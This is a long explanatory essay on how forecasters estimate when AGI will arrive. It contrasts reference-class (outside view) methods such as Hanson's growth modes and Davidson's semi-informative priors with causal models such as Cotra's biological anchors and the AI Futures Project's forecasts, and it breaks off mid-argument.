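# Inside and outside views on AI timelines, and when to discount a confident forecast as bias

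## The dispute and its terms

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach some stated level. People most often ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as people at most cognitive work, though nearly every forecaster defines the exact threshold differently. Some ask instead about transformative AI, which would change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress.

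Informed people disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive, and they also disagree about how to forecast it. An *outside view* forecast starts from how often similar things have happened, or how quickly, and sets aside the details of the present case. An *inside view* forecast starts from those details: what drives AI progress and how far it still has to go. Someone who reasons from past cases sees a confident early date as the usual enthusiasm of people close to a project, while someone with a detailed model of AI may see a late date as a refusal to examine the evidence.

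### The forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is at the long end of the range. It reports a survey from April and May of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run questions. The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. It then asked in what year this would happen, assuming that it does. The median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065; the median superforecaster gave 2047. Because the 2050 date depends on that assumption, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, rather than 50%. This is a rough estimate,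 made by multiplying two medians that come from separate answers.

To meet the standard, a commercially available system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same article describes the standard differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work.

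The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, has forecasts at the short end of the range. It forecasts two main milestones. An *automated coder* arrives when an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is what the group means by AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Both also moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) had put those medians at December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland, so the new ones are roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033.

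In its latest update, of 16 August, the AI Futures Project says its forecasts have moved slightly earlier since April. Brendan Halstead, a co-author giving his own numbers for the first time, puts the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. A reader's comment on the project's blog takes Kokotajlo's median for AGI to be November 2028 now. All these dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The project settled on that condition only in August. Before then, its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were assuming the opposite. The institute's question has no such condition, so its panellists had to allow for regulation and every other source of delay. This difference between the questions explains part of the twenty-year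 gap, though it is hard to believe that it explains most of it.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, falls in between. In early 2025, the median forecast for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, with the middle half of the probability running from late 2026 to 2038. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions put the median at October 2032, and another reader of the AI Futures blog reported February 2033 on 4 September. The question's criteria include a two-hour adversarial Turing test and a robot that can assemble a model Ferrari from instructions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that this definition is too strict in one way, because robotics lags and AI might do most remote jobs before it can build the car. It is also too loose, because a system might meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.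 The article also suggests that Metaculus may draw people who are unusually keen on AI.

The definition alone can move the forecast date by years. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* uses a bar described in its text as somewhat lower, with tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. In the July list, the median for that question was August 2028, four years earlier than for the question with the higher bar.

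Experts also disagree with one another. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, split the variation in the institute's expert forecasts, across all its questions, into each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Each made up about half, so a reader who adopts one randomly chosen expert's view accounts for only about half of the total uncertainty.

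The two ends also disagree about the years well before 2050. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. When the institute's survey opened on 20 April, the best figure at 80% success was an hour and a half. The median expert expected eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Kokotajlo estimated that month that the horizon would double every four months, which would take it from an hour and a half to eight hours in about ten months. By 8 May METR had added a model at 3 hours 6 minutes, close to the 3.4 and 3.5 hours that experts and superforecasters expected for the end of the year. That is evidence against the panel's short-run forecasts. How much it bears on 2050 depends on how far an eight-hour software task is from the work of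 a whole profession, which is the question on which the two ends differ most.

### Where the two views come from

The distinction between inside and outside views began with a school textbook. In a 2023 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalled working about fifty years earlier with a team at the Hebrew University on a high-school text about judgement and decision making. When the work seemed to be going well, he asked everyone to write down separately when they would hand a completed book to the Ministry of Education. Their estimates ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how other groups had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in under seven or eight years, and few that had kept going beyond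 ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average compared with the others.

Forecasters call the other teams a *reference class*, the set of past cases to which one compares the present case. The 40% is a *base rate*, how often an outcome occurred in that class. The story is instructive because the expert knew the record of similar teams and still wrote down an optimistic estimate like everybody else. Kahneman recalled that even after hearing the figures, he "idiotically" did not act on them.

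Kahneman and Dan Lovallo defined the contrast between the inside and outside views in a 1993 paper, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. In the passage that Kokotajlo quotes in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), they describe the outside view as using "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects" rather than forecasting in detail how a project will unfold.

Experiments on the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own projects to go faster than they do, support the same conclusion. *Inside/Outside View*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives results from two experiments that Buehler, Griffin and Ross describe. In one, Japanese students expected, on average, to finish an essay ten days before the deadline, but finished one day before. When the researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, their average answer was also one day before.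 In the other, students who had to picture where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a control group that only had to give a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before.

The essay result matches the curriculum story, in that people remembered past cases accurately but didn't use them in their estimates. The shopping result is a bigger problem for people who build detailed scenarios, because imagining the steps made the estimates worse. But the students had done these chores before, and Christmas shopping changes little from one year to the next. Whether AI has any past cases that are nearly as similar is a separate dispute.

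A post on the blog Overcoming Bias then brought the terms to the online community around LessWrong, where many of the arguments about AI timelines took place. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made them popular, and Philip Tetlock's *Superforecasting* tied them to the habits of accurate forecasters. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, records two newer meanings. In the first, the inside view is what someone concludes by individual reasoning alone, and the outside view is what the same person concludes after noticing that others disagree. In the second, the terms refer to the first-person and third-person perspectives on a situation, as when a patient explains their behaviour by reasons and a psychiatrist explains it by brain chemistry.

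### Kokotajlo's two lists

Around 2019, Kokotajlo wrote a long summary of *Superforecasting* and recommended using the outside view far more than comes naturally. Two years later he thought the term "outside view" was doing more harm than good. He listed the things people had called the outside view or the inside view, working from what he called a fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations. He did not pair the entries, but the overlap is easy to see when they are placed side by side.

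| Called "outside view" | Called "inside view" |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | A detailed model of the mechanisms |
| Extrapolating a trend | Extrapolating a trend, with an argument for choosing that trend |
| Deferring to the many: expert surveys, markets, conventional wisdom | Deferring to the few people one trusts most |
| Averaging several methods, with weights set by intuition | Having any model at all |
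| Correcting for a suspected bias, one's own or other people's | Drawing on expertise in the subject |
| Distrusting a claim because it sounds weird | Intuition from imagining the case in detail |
| Priors, including ones that rest on raw intuition | |
| Ajeya Cotra's timelines model | Ajeya Cotra's timelines model |

Cotra's model, which estimates when developers will have enough computing power to train transformative AI, is listed as both an inside view and an outside view. According to Kokotajlo, this is because it looks like an inside view compared with extrapolating GDP, and like an outside view compared with taking the word of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Trend extrapolation is just as hard to classify, because the same line through the same data is classed differently once someone gives a reason for drawing it.

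He complained partly that the phrase "outside view" was confusing. When someone says that AGI soon is unlikely "on the outside view", the listener can't tell whether the claim rests on a dataset or only on a feeling that the idea is strange. His more serious objection was that people cited research supporting the use of reference classes to justify other things, such as moving an estimate by a gut-feel amount to offset a bias they suspected. He loosely guessed that perhaps a fifth of the uses he heard involved a reference class at all. He also kept meeting people who recommended that forecasters take some outside views, add an inside view only if they feel like experts, and blend them by intuition, which he wrote was not Tetlock's advice.

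So he proposed that people drop both terms and name the method they mean, such as "reference class", "trend", "deference" or "wild guess". He thought every method on both lists was appropriate in some situations, even the distrust of weird claims.

One later reviewer thought this went much too far, arguing that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes to retire those words. The reviewer saw tabooing a word as a way to remember why one formed the concept, and then to keep using it with more care. Kokotajlo called this moderate version very sensible but stood by the strong one. He thought the question was what happens in real conversations, about which both had only anecdotes.

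Another reply makes a better case for keeping the words, arguing that the items on each list do have something in common. Outside-style reasoning treats patterns as evidence, while inside-style reasoning depends on specific claims about how things work. That description seems right, and it explains why trend extrapolation is a borderline case, since the trend is a pattern but the reason for trusting it is usually a mechanism. The reply does not, however, defend the ideas that worried Kokotajlo, that "outside" means "backed by science" and that a question has only one outside view. Without those ideas, the labels are harmless but not very informative. An "outside view" has scientific support only where someone can name the reference class and count the cases.

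Kokotajlo's own current forecasts don't fit neatly into either the inside or the outside view. The August update extrapolates three trends (how much AI speeds up programmers, AI company revenue, and METR's time horizon) and feeds them into a *causal model*, an explicit account of what drives AI progress. It then averages the results using weights that each author chooses.

### Impressions, considered views and calibration

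One of the terms Kokotajlo offered as a replacement is *independent impression*, which means what a person would believe if they gave no weight to anyone else's opinion. Its counterpart, which is not on his list, is the *all-things-considered view*, what they believe after giving those opinions their weight. Mixing them up causes double counting. If ten people each publish a view that already relies on the other nine, anyone who treats these as ten separate opinions counts much of the evidence several times. Deference can also affect a model's inputs, where it is easy to miss. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied that the extra speed programmers get from AI was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months in his model, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had a sense that doubling takes longer. AI Futures uses "all-things-considered"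 a little more widely, for any adjustment to a model's output, including one for mistakes in the model. Halstead, for example, gave 60% for January 2030 because he thought the model's 70% was too confident.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many settled forecasts, and AGI will arrive once at most, so we can't establish that someone is calibrated from their AGI forecast alone. Calibration also doesn't require insight, since someone who always quotes the correct base rate can be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing specific about the case at hand.

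It also helps to check which number a forecaster gave before judging their confidence. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A mode is the most likely year, and it can fall well before the median when the distribution has a long tail of later years. In January 2026 the AI Futures authors complained that several newspapers, including the Guardian, had compared an old mode with newer figures of a different kind and had written as though they had once been sure of 2027. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

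### Three questions in one

Kokotajlo's lists look jumbled because their entries address different questions. Reference classes, trends and causal models concern how to forecast, and people who agree on that can still disagree about the date. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and most of their data, yet their April medians for the automated coder were two years apart. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, a co-author guesses that the biggest difference outside the model's explicit parameters is "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents leads.

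Expert surveys, markets and a trusted few are different answers to the question of whom to defer to. The choice depends on who counts as an *epistemic peer*, someone about as likely as you to be right on the question, judged before the disagreement came to light. *Modesty* is the view that you should give your own reasoning little more weight than that of equally well-placed people who disagree. It doesn't imply any particular forecasting method, since the people you defer to may have used base rates, causal models or neither.

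Correcting for other people's bias means deciding whom to discount, and in practice much distrust of weird claims does the same. Both shift the subject from AI to the people talking about it. Before discounting those people, one can try an *ideological Turing test*, which checks whether one can state an opposing view well enough to be taken for someone who holds it. Lifland's forecasts show how much a discount can matter. In 2021 his median was about 2060, and he was applying a rule of thumb that people drawn to AI and AI safety lean towards short timelines. The selection effect he suspected may well be real, but it gave him no figure for how far to adjust. His median moved to about 2050 by July 2022 because of two benchmark results that he and the forecasting crowd had badly underestimated.

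## The case for starting from base rates

People who forecast from base rates may know as much about AI as anyone else, but they doubt that knowing the details makes a person good at guessing the date. Kahneman's curriculum expert knew his project in detail and still misjudged when it would be finished.

One reason for this doubt is that adding steps to a story makes it feel more convincing but less likely to come true. Suppose a path to AGI needs five developments by 2032, and each has an 80% chance of arriving in time. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them arrive is only 33%, but a reader who finds every step plausible will probably find the whole story plausible too. However, a scenario may describe just one of many routes to AGI, in which case the chance of AGI by 2032 is higher than the chance of that scenario.

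People also tend to treat their own case as special. In some respects it always is, but unplanned events, such as an illness or a quarrel, often delay projects. Plans leave these events out because nobody can list them in advance, while past completion times include the delays that similar surprises caused earlier teams.

Even a crude comparison with past cases can beat a careful plan. Someone budgeting for a railway can look up how far earlier railways overran their estimates and add the typical overrun, without knowing what will go wrong this time. The comparison is rough because railways differ, but it corrects for hopeful planners' habit of underestimating costs. A simple formula has a related advantage over an expert's judgement, because it gives the same fact the same weight every time.

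The planning-fallacy experiments and Tetlock's work on accurate forecasters support starting from base rates, but both concern questions with comparable cases that have already ended. Nobody has built AGI, so forecasters have to take a base rate from something else. One detailed attempt uses the history of economic growth, and another uses the history of ambitious research.

### Hanson's growth modes

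In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) looked for a pattern in the few times the whole economy sped up. He started from the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce. He replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, which gave him 54 data points going back to two million BC. He then tried to fit these points with a few *growth modes*, periods in which output doubles at a fixed interval.

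He needed only three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. For comparison, he added an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, because the largest brains had kept doubling in size at a roughly steady rate for about 550 million years. Each speed-up below is one mode's doubling time divided by the next mode's.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
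|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson got the last column by assuming that the next speed-up would be as large as one of the previous three and applying each in turn to the 6.3 years. He called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

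The 6.3-year doubling time is easy to miss because people usually quote 15 years for the industrial economy. Hanson himself used 15 years in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). The article gave doubling times of about 250,000, 900 and 15 years, with speed-ups of about 250 and 60 times, and predicted that the economy would next double in "a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months. His 2006 essay *Next Really Big Enormous Thing* has a similar mismatch. It mentions the 15 years, then predicts a doubling time of seven to sixteen days. Its stated speed-ups of 150 to 300 times produce roughly that range only if one starts from 6.3 years.

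The shorter figure comes from how he joined the modes together. If *x* and *y* are the outputs of an old and a new mode, his preferred model combines them as

$$(x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

When *a* is 1, this is ordinary addition. A large *a* makes the economy switch abruptly to the faster mode, and an *a* close to zero makes the change very gradual. The best fit was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Because the change to industry is so gradual, today's doubling time of 15 years is, in the model, a stage on the way to a shorter one, and industry doesn't overtake the older mode until 2020. The fitted curve is heading towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, and the world economy hasn't yet grown that fast.

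Hanson also tried adding the modes, which fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. This version needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found difficult to interpret. It also puts the industrial doubling time at 15 years, so the most recent speed-up is only about fourfold. The next doubling time could then be anything from 0.05 years (less than three weeks) to four years. The famous prediction of a week or two therefore depends on choosing one curve over another that fits the data almost as well.

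The dates are even less certain. They depend on a different assumption, that the economy grows by a similar amount in each mode before the next one begins. Hunting accounted for 8.9 doublings of world product and farming for 7.6, while industry had already accounted for more than 9.2 when Hanson wrote. By that standard, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If industry instead lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the date is 2072. A slightly different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120, and the added-up model gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162.

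Hanson tested both models by refitting them to data only up to 1900. His preferred model gave an industrial doubling time of 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data, but moved the date when industry takes over from 2020 to about 2060. As a result, it predicted that the economy would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold. The added-up model's prediction of 35-fold growth was much closer. Hanson concluded that his timing estimates seemed less reliable than his growth-rate estimates. The test is useful but fairly lenient, since he chose the form of both models after seeing the twentieth century.

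Someone who accepts the argument should expect the next change to be quick once it begins, but can't say much about when it will begin. In the 2008 article, Hanson estimated that the economy would be doubling every year within three years of a noticeable change, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. *Testing My Growth Model*, a later blog post of his, predicts a new mode "within a century or so". One commenter replied that this is hardly a prediction, because if growth took off in 2130, almost everyone who remembered the forecast would be dead. That is a fair criticism of the date, but the predicted speed is bold. Hanson's abstract for a later version of the paper is more cautious, claiming only that the pattern "weakly suggests" it.

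The growth data contain nothing about AI. Hanson reached AI by asking what could speed up the whole economy. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly on wages, so he thought the cause would have to be something that replaces human labour or makes it far more productive. His favoured candidate was a computer copy of a human brain. This step from growth to AI is a causal argument, and anyone who wants to derive an AI date from the growth modes has to make a similar one.

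Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the main timeline models in about 2022, describes a model based on Hanson's growth modes. It turns the number of doublings between past changes into a probability for the next one, then adds an assumption about how likely AI is to be the cause. The result is a 3% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 21% by 2100. Hanson himself thought a dramatic change within a century was likely. His growth modes can still produce such low numbers because, with only a handful of past changes to learn from, the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of waiting times, and some distributions allow for extremely long waits.

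### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the history of AI research instead. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and has since learned only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived. He then asked what chance this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

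Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession. If the sun has risen on *N* days in a row and you know nothing else about it, the rule puts the chance that it rises tomorrow at (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). You get the same fraction by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. He treated each year of AI research as a trial that could have produced AGI and didn't. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance for the next year and about 20% for the sixteen years to 2036.

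Davidson thought this far too high. Before any research has happened, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten, which nobody should have believed in 1956. The estimate also depends on the length of a trial. The chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99% with one-month trials and falls to 83% with two-year trials.

So he replaced the 50% with a smaller number, the *first-trial probability*, written here as *p*. After *n* failed years, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(1/*p* + *n*). (A further setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. This is the formula for his usual choice, and his alternative makes little difference when *p* is small.) To find the chance of success within *m* more years, first multiply together the chances of failing in each of them:

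$$\frac{1/p+n-1}{1/p+n}\times\frac{1/p+n}{1/p+n+1}\times\cdots\times\frac{1/p+n+m-2}{1/p+n+m-1}$$

Each denominator cancels with the next numerator, which leaves only the first numerator and the last denominator. Subtracting what remains from 1 gives the chance of success:

$$\frac{m}{1/p+n+m-1}$$

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, about seventy years will have passed without it since 1956. The chance that it arrives in the following ten years is 2.6% if *p* is 1/300, 5.6% if *p* is 1/100, and 12.3% if *p* is Laplace's 1/2. Someone who set *p* at 1/300 in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years.

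Raising *p* further hardly increases the forecast. Even if *p* were almost 1, the formula would give no more than 12.5%, because seventy failures would outweigh the initial optimism. But lowering *p* can bring the forecast arbitrarily close to zero. The 12.5% limit also depends on starting the count in 1956 and treating every year alike.

### What counts as a trial

A year is a poor unit for a trial if research is speeding up, so Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total research effort ever put into AI as a trial. This fits a common view in economics that progress depends on proportional increases in effort, so a field has to keep growing to keep advancing at the same rate. He estimated from the number of published papers that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, and compared this with 4.3% for American research as a whole.

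At those rates, AI research runs about two and a half times as many trials each year as an ordinary field. The 64 years of failure up to 2020 count as about 159 ordinary years, which lowers the forecast, but the next 16 years count as about 40, which raises it. When *p* is 1/300, the second effect is larger, because the 300 in the denominator stays fixed and is larger than the number of failures. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, twice the 4% that Davidson got from calendar years. The same adjustment raises the chance of AGI in the ten years after the end of 2026 from 2.6% to about 5%.

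Davidson also counted trials in computing power, with each trial being a 1% increase in the most that anyone had used to develop a single AI system. These trials can accumulate quickly, because computing keeps getting cheaper and developers had been spending more on it. He guessed that one doubling of research was worth about five doublings of computing power, based partly on an OpenAI study of image recognition. The study found that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for the same performance 44-fold in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, in a period when total research effort roughly doubled.

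Davidson's central estimate from computing power was 15% by 2036, partly because of faster growth and partly because he gave half the weight to versions that start counting only once AI developers had roughly the computing power of a human brain. Those versions leave out nearly all the earlier failures. Davidson admitted that his biological comparisons departed somewhat from the spirit of the report. They also make the method less of an outside view, because it now assumes that computing power drives progress and that failures on weak computers are little evidence.

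Combining the three kinds of trial, with a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, gave him an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More cautious or more aggressive choices gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100. He published these figures in 2021, and they condition only on AGI not having arrived by the end of 2020. He also calculated that the central estimate for 2036 falls to 4.6% if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025, and that is the better figure to use now.

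These probabilities are far below most other forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 80%, four times Davidson's figure for 2100, although the two definitions differ. In Epoch's review, all three outside-view models had medians after 2100, while Cotra's model based on computing power had a median of 2052. Epoch's staff rated Davidson's model the best of the outside-view models, but gave it a weight of 0.28, compared with 0.50 for Cotra's.

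### Where the first-trial probability comes from

AI research has produced no AGI in seventy years, but a record with no successes is weak evidence about *p*. The chance of seventy failures in a row is 81% if *p* is 1/300 and 93% if it is 1/1000. The failures therefore give almost no reason to prefer one value to the other, even though the first leads to a forecast nearly three times as high. Davidson's own calendar-year estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 ranged from 12% when *p* was 1/50 to 0.5% when it was 1/3000.

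Davidson agreed that *p* was the most important input and the hardest to pin down. He replied that other kinds of project can help estimate it, even if none closely resembles AGI, and he used four.

| Reference class | Davidson's reasoning | Suggested *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to develop | His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years, but a list of successes leaves out the failures | Above 1/3000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 if optimistic |
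| Technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | A high *p* for all of them would predict too many breakthroughs each decade | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | There have been perhaps two, and AGI is less likely than some such change | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians solve an open one with about this probability each year | About 1/170 |

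He considered the first class the most informative. The mathematical conjectures had the best data but were the least similar to AGI. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. He called all four arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. The four classes don't seem to be independent measurements of one quantity, so their rough agreement isn't very strong evidence. But unlike a bare feeling that AGI is far off, they give readers something specific to argue about.

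Davidson also pointed out that a very low forecast requires a very low *p*. For example, giving AGI only a 1% chance over the ten years from the end of 2026 requires a *p* of about 1/900 if trials are calendar years. That is equivalent to having believed, before anyone had tried, that AGI would probably take more than nine hundred years. The failures so far don't support that belief, though there may be other reasons for it. The failures mainly make very confident short timelines harder to justify from the history alone. This reply is more persuasive as an answer to people who are nearly certain that AGI is far away than as a defence of 1/300.

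A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the report on LessWrong, had a more basic objection: AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. The reader called the result "useless". Davidson answers part of this in his report. He shows that a suitable probability distribution over the total time or effort AGI might need gives the same forecasts without any trials. He also tried assuming that AGI requires several separate achievements. When he kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same, his 4.2% for 2036 rose to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. So the forecast doesn't depend much on treating research as a series of trials, though it still depends on the initial guess about how hard AGI is.

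Davidson offered his result as a starting point, to be adjusted in light of other evidence. He deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems can do and how they work, though he said that for some people this would be the most important evidence. He also said his framework is of little use when we can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. For example, the number of transistors on a chip has risen steadily, so we can predict when it will pass some threshold by extending the trend, without Laplace's rule. People who forecast from causal models think AI progress has become measurable enough to treat in much the same way.

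## The case for reasoning from causal models of AI

A base rate is a good guide only while the causes behind it stay much the same. Suppose a merchant in the 1840s kept records of how long his letters took to reach the next city. He could have forecast delivery times very well from those records until the telegraph line opened. But to predict that a telegraph was coming, or how much faster it would be, he would have needed to know something about telegraphs, which his records didn't cover.

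People who forecast from causal models think the history of AI can mislead in the same way. If computing power drives progress, as some of Davidson's own versions assumed, the seventy years without AGI are poor evidence about the next ten. They are better evidence if progress depends on rare new ideas. The number of years alone doesn't show whether progress depends on computing power or new ideas.

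The obvious worry is that detailed reasoning about one's own case is what misled Kahneman's textbook team.

### The weak inside view

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and the founder of LessWrong, offered a compromise in his November 2008 essay *The Weak Inside View*, part of a debate with Hanson that later came out as a book. Yudkowsky accepted that precise inside-view forecasts are likely to fail when planners are biased or don't understand the causes at work, but he thought outside views also fail when the causes change enough. In that situation, he recommended working out where the biggest changes would lead and describing the consequences in words, without precise numbers.

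For example, he predicted, without giving a year, that once AI systems could improve themselves, one project would pull rapidly ahead of the rest of the world. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he preferred to make "weak, vague predictions" from causal reasoning rather than argue about which past event AI most resembles.

A commenter on LessWrong asked whether there was evidence that this method does considerably better than chance. Hanson agreed that someone should collect it, and wanted a dataset of past topics showing what each style of analysis suggested at the time and who turned out to be right. He was sceptical of the weak inside view but said he would defer to systematic data, and he admitted that asking for such data meant taking an outside view of the dispute. His request is reasonable but hard to meet, because vague predictions are difficult to score.

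A weak inside view also gives no AI timeline, and someone deciding whether to begin a long degree needs some idea of how likely advanced AI is to arrive by a given year. Cotra and the AI Futures Project therefore went further than Yudkowsky recommended and built causal models that produce dates.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra set out her computing-power model in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, and the blogger Scott Alexander explains her method in *Biological Anchors*. She first estimated how much computation the human brain performs. She then estimated how much computation developers would need, using 2020 methods, to train a neural network that performs as much computation as a brain. In her model, this requirement falls over time as researchers find more efficient algorithms, while developers can afford more computation each year because chips get cheaper and companies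 spend more. AI arrives when developers can afford the computation they need.

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Nobody knew how many a transformative system would take, so Cotra used several guesses from biology, the *anchors* that give the method its name. Some started from the brain and varied how far ahead the system had to plan, from seconds to years. Another was the total computation in the brains of all animals over evolutionary history. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, and the combined forecast had a median in the early 2050s.

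In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander checked the forecast against more recent data and found that much of it had held up. Cotra expected AI to keep improving as companies bought more computing power, and she came close on both the growth of spending and the fall in hardware prices. Her biggest mistake was assuming that better algorithms would make each unit of computation only about 30% more useful every year. John Crox, who assessed a related model of Davidson's in 2025, used Epoch AI's figure of 200% a year, which is a tripling.

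Forecasters combine algorithms and hardware into *effective computing power*, the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it. Cotra expected this to grow 3.6-fold a year, but on Epoch's figures it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander puts the distance her model had to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillion-fold increase. If *g* is the yearly growth factor, covering that distance takes

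$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} g}\ \text{years}$$

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years needed from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Same, but algorithms improve 68% a year | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Same, but algorithms improve 200% a year | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| All of Epoch's figures | 10.7-fold | 12 |

The first row gives 2042, about ten years before Cotra's median, so this calculation is too simple to reproduce her model. But it shows how much the result depends on the growth rate, and that correcting the estimate for algorithms alone removes most of the error.

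The 68% in the second row comes from Cotra's main source on algorithms, the same OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson used. Its results imply that the computation needed halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower pace for two reasons. The study's researchers were working on a narrow problem with a clear score, while nobody could yet work directly on reducing the computation needed to train transformative AI. A transformative system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These reasons were sensible, but the adjustment moved the estimate in the wrong direction. The unadjusted figure was already far too low, because image recognition was by then an easy task with few improvements left to find. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can vary tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones.

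Cotra had warned readers about this number, writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted that warning when he argued that the elaborate forecast depended on one or two guesses, though he was mainly worried about a different guess, that computer chips would keep improving. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for some key inputs. He seems to have been right, since Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median of a typical forecast today.

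Davidson's model builds on Cotra's by adding the effect of AI speeding up research. When Crox put Epoch's figures into it, the forecast for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound and one bad input made the original forecast wrong. That is too generous, because we can't yet check the 2030 forecast. The corrected model agrees with what many forecasters now believe, but they formed those beliefs after watching the same growth in computing, so the agreement isn't independent evidence for the model.

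### Whether the brain comparison carries any information

Yudkowsky thought better inputs couldn't fix the forecast. He didn't trust the anchors, because you can't infer how much computation a machine built on different principles will need from how much a brain performs. He also thought that if the methods of 2020 could only deliver AGI in the 2050s, researchers would probably discover better ones first, which would make the calculation irrelevant.

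*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* defends the first part of his objection with an example. Suppose you estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States by multiplying and dividing five quantities, and each guess is off by a factor of two. Some guesses will be too high and others too low, so the answer will typically be off by a factor of less than five. But this works only if every guess is roughly right. If one quantity has nothing to do with the answer, four good guesses for the others won't make the estimate accurate.

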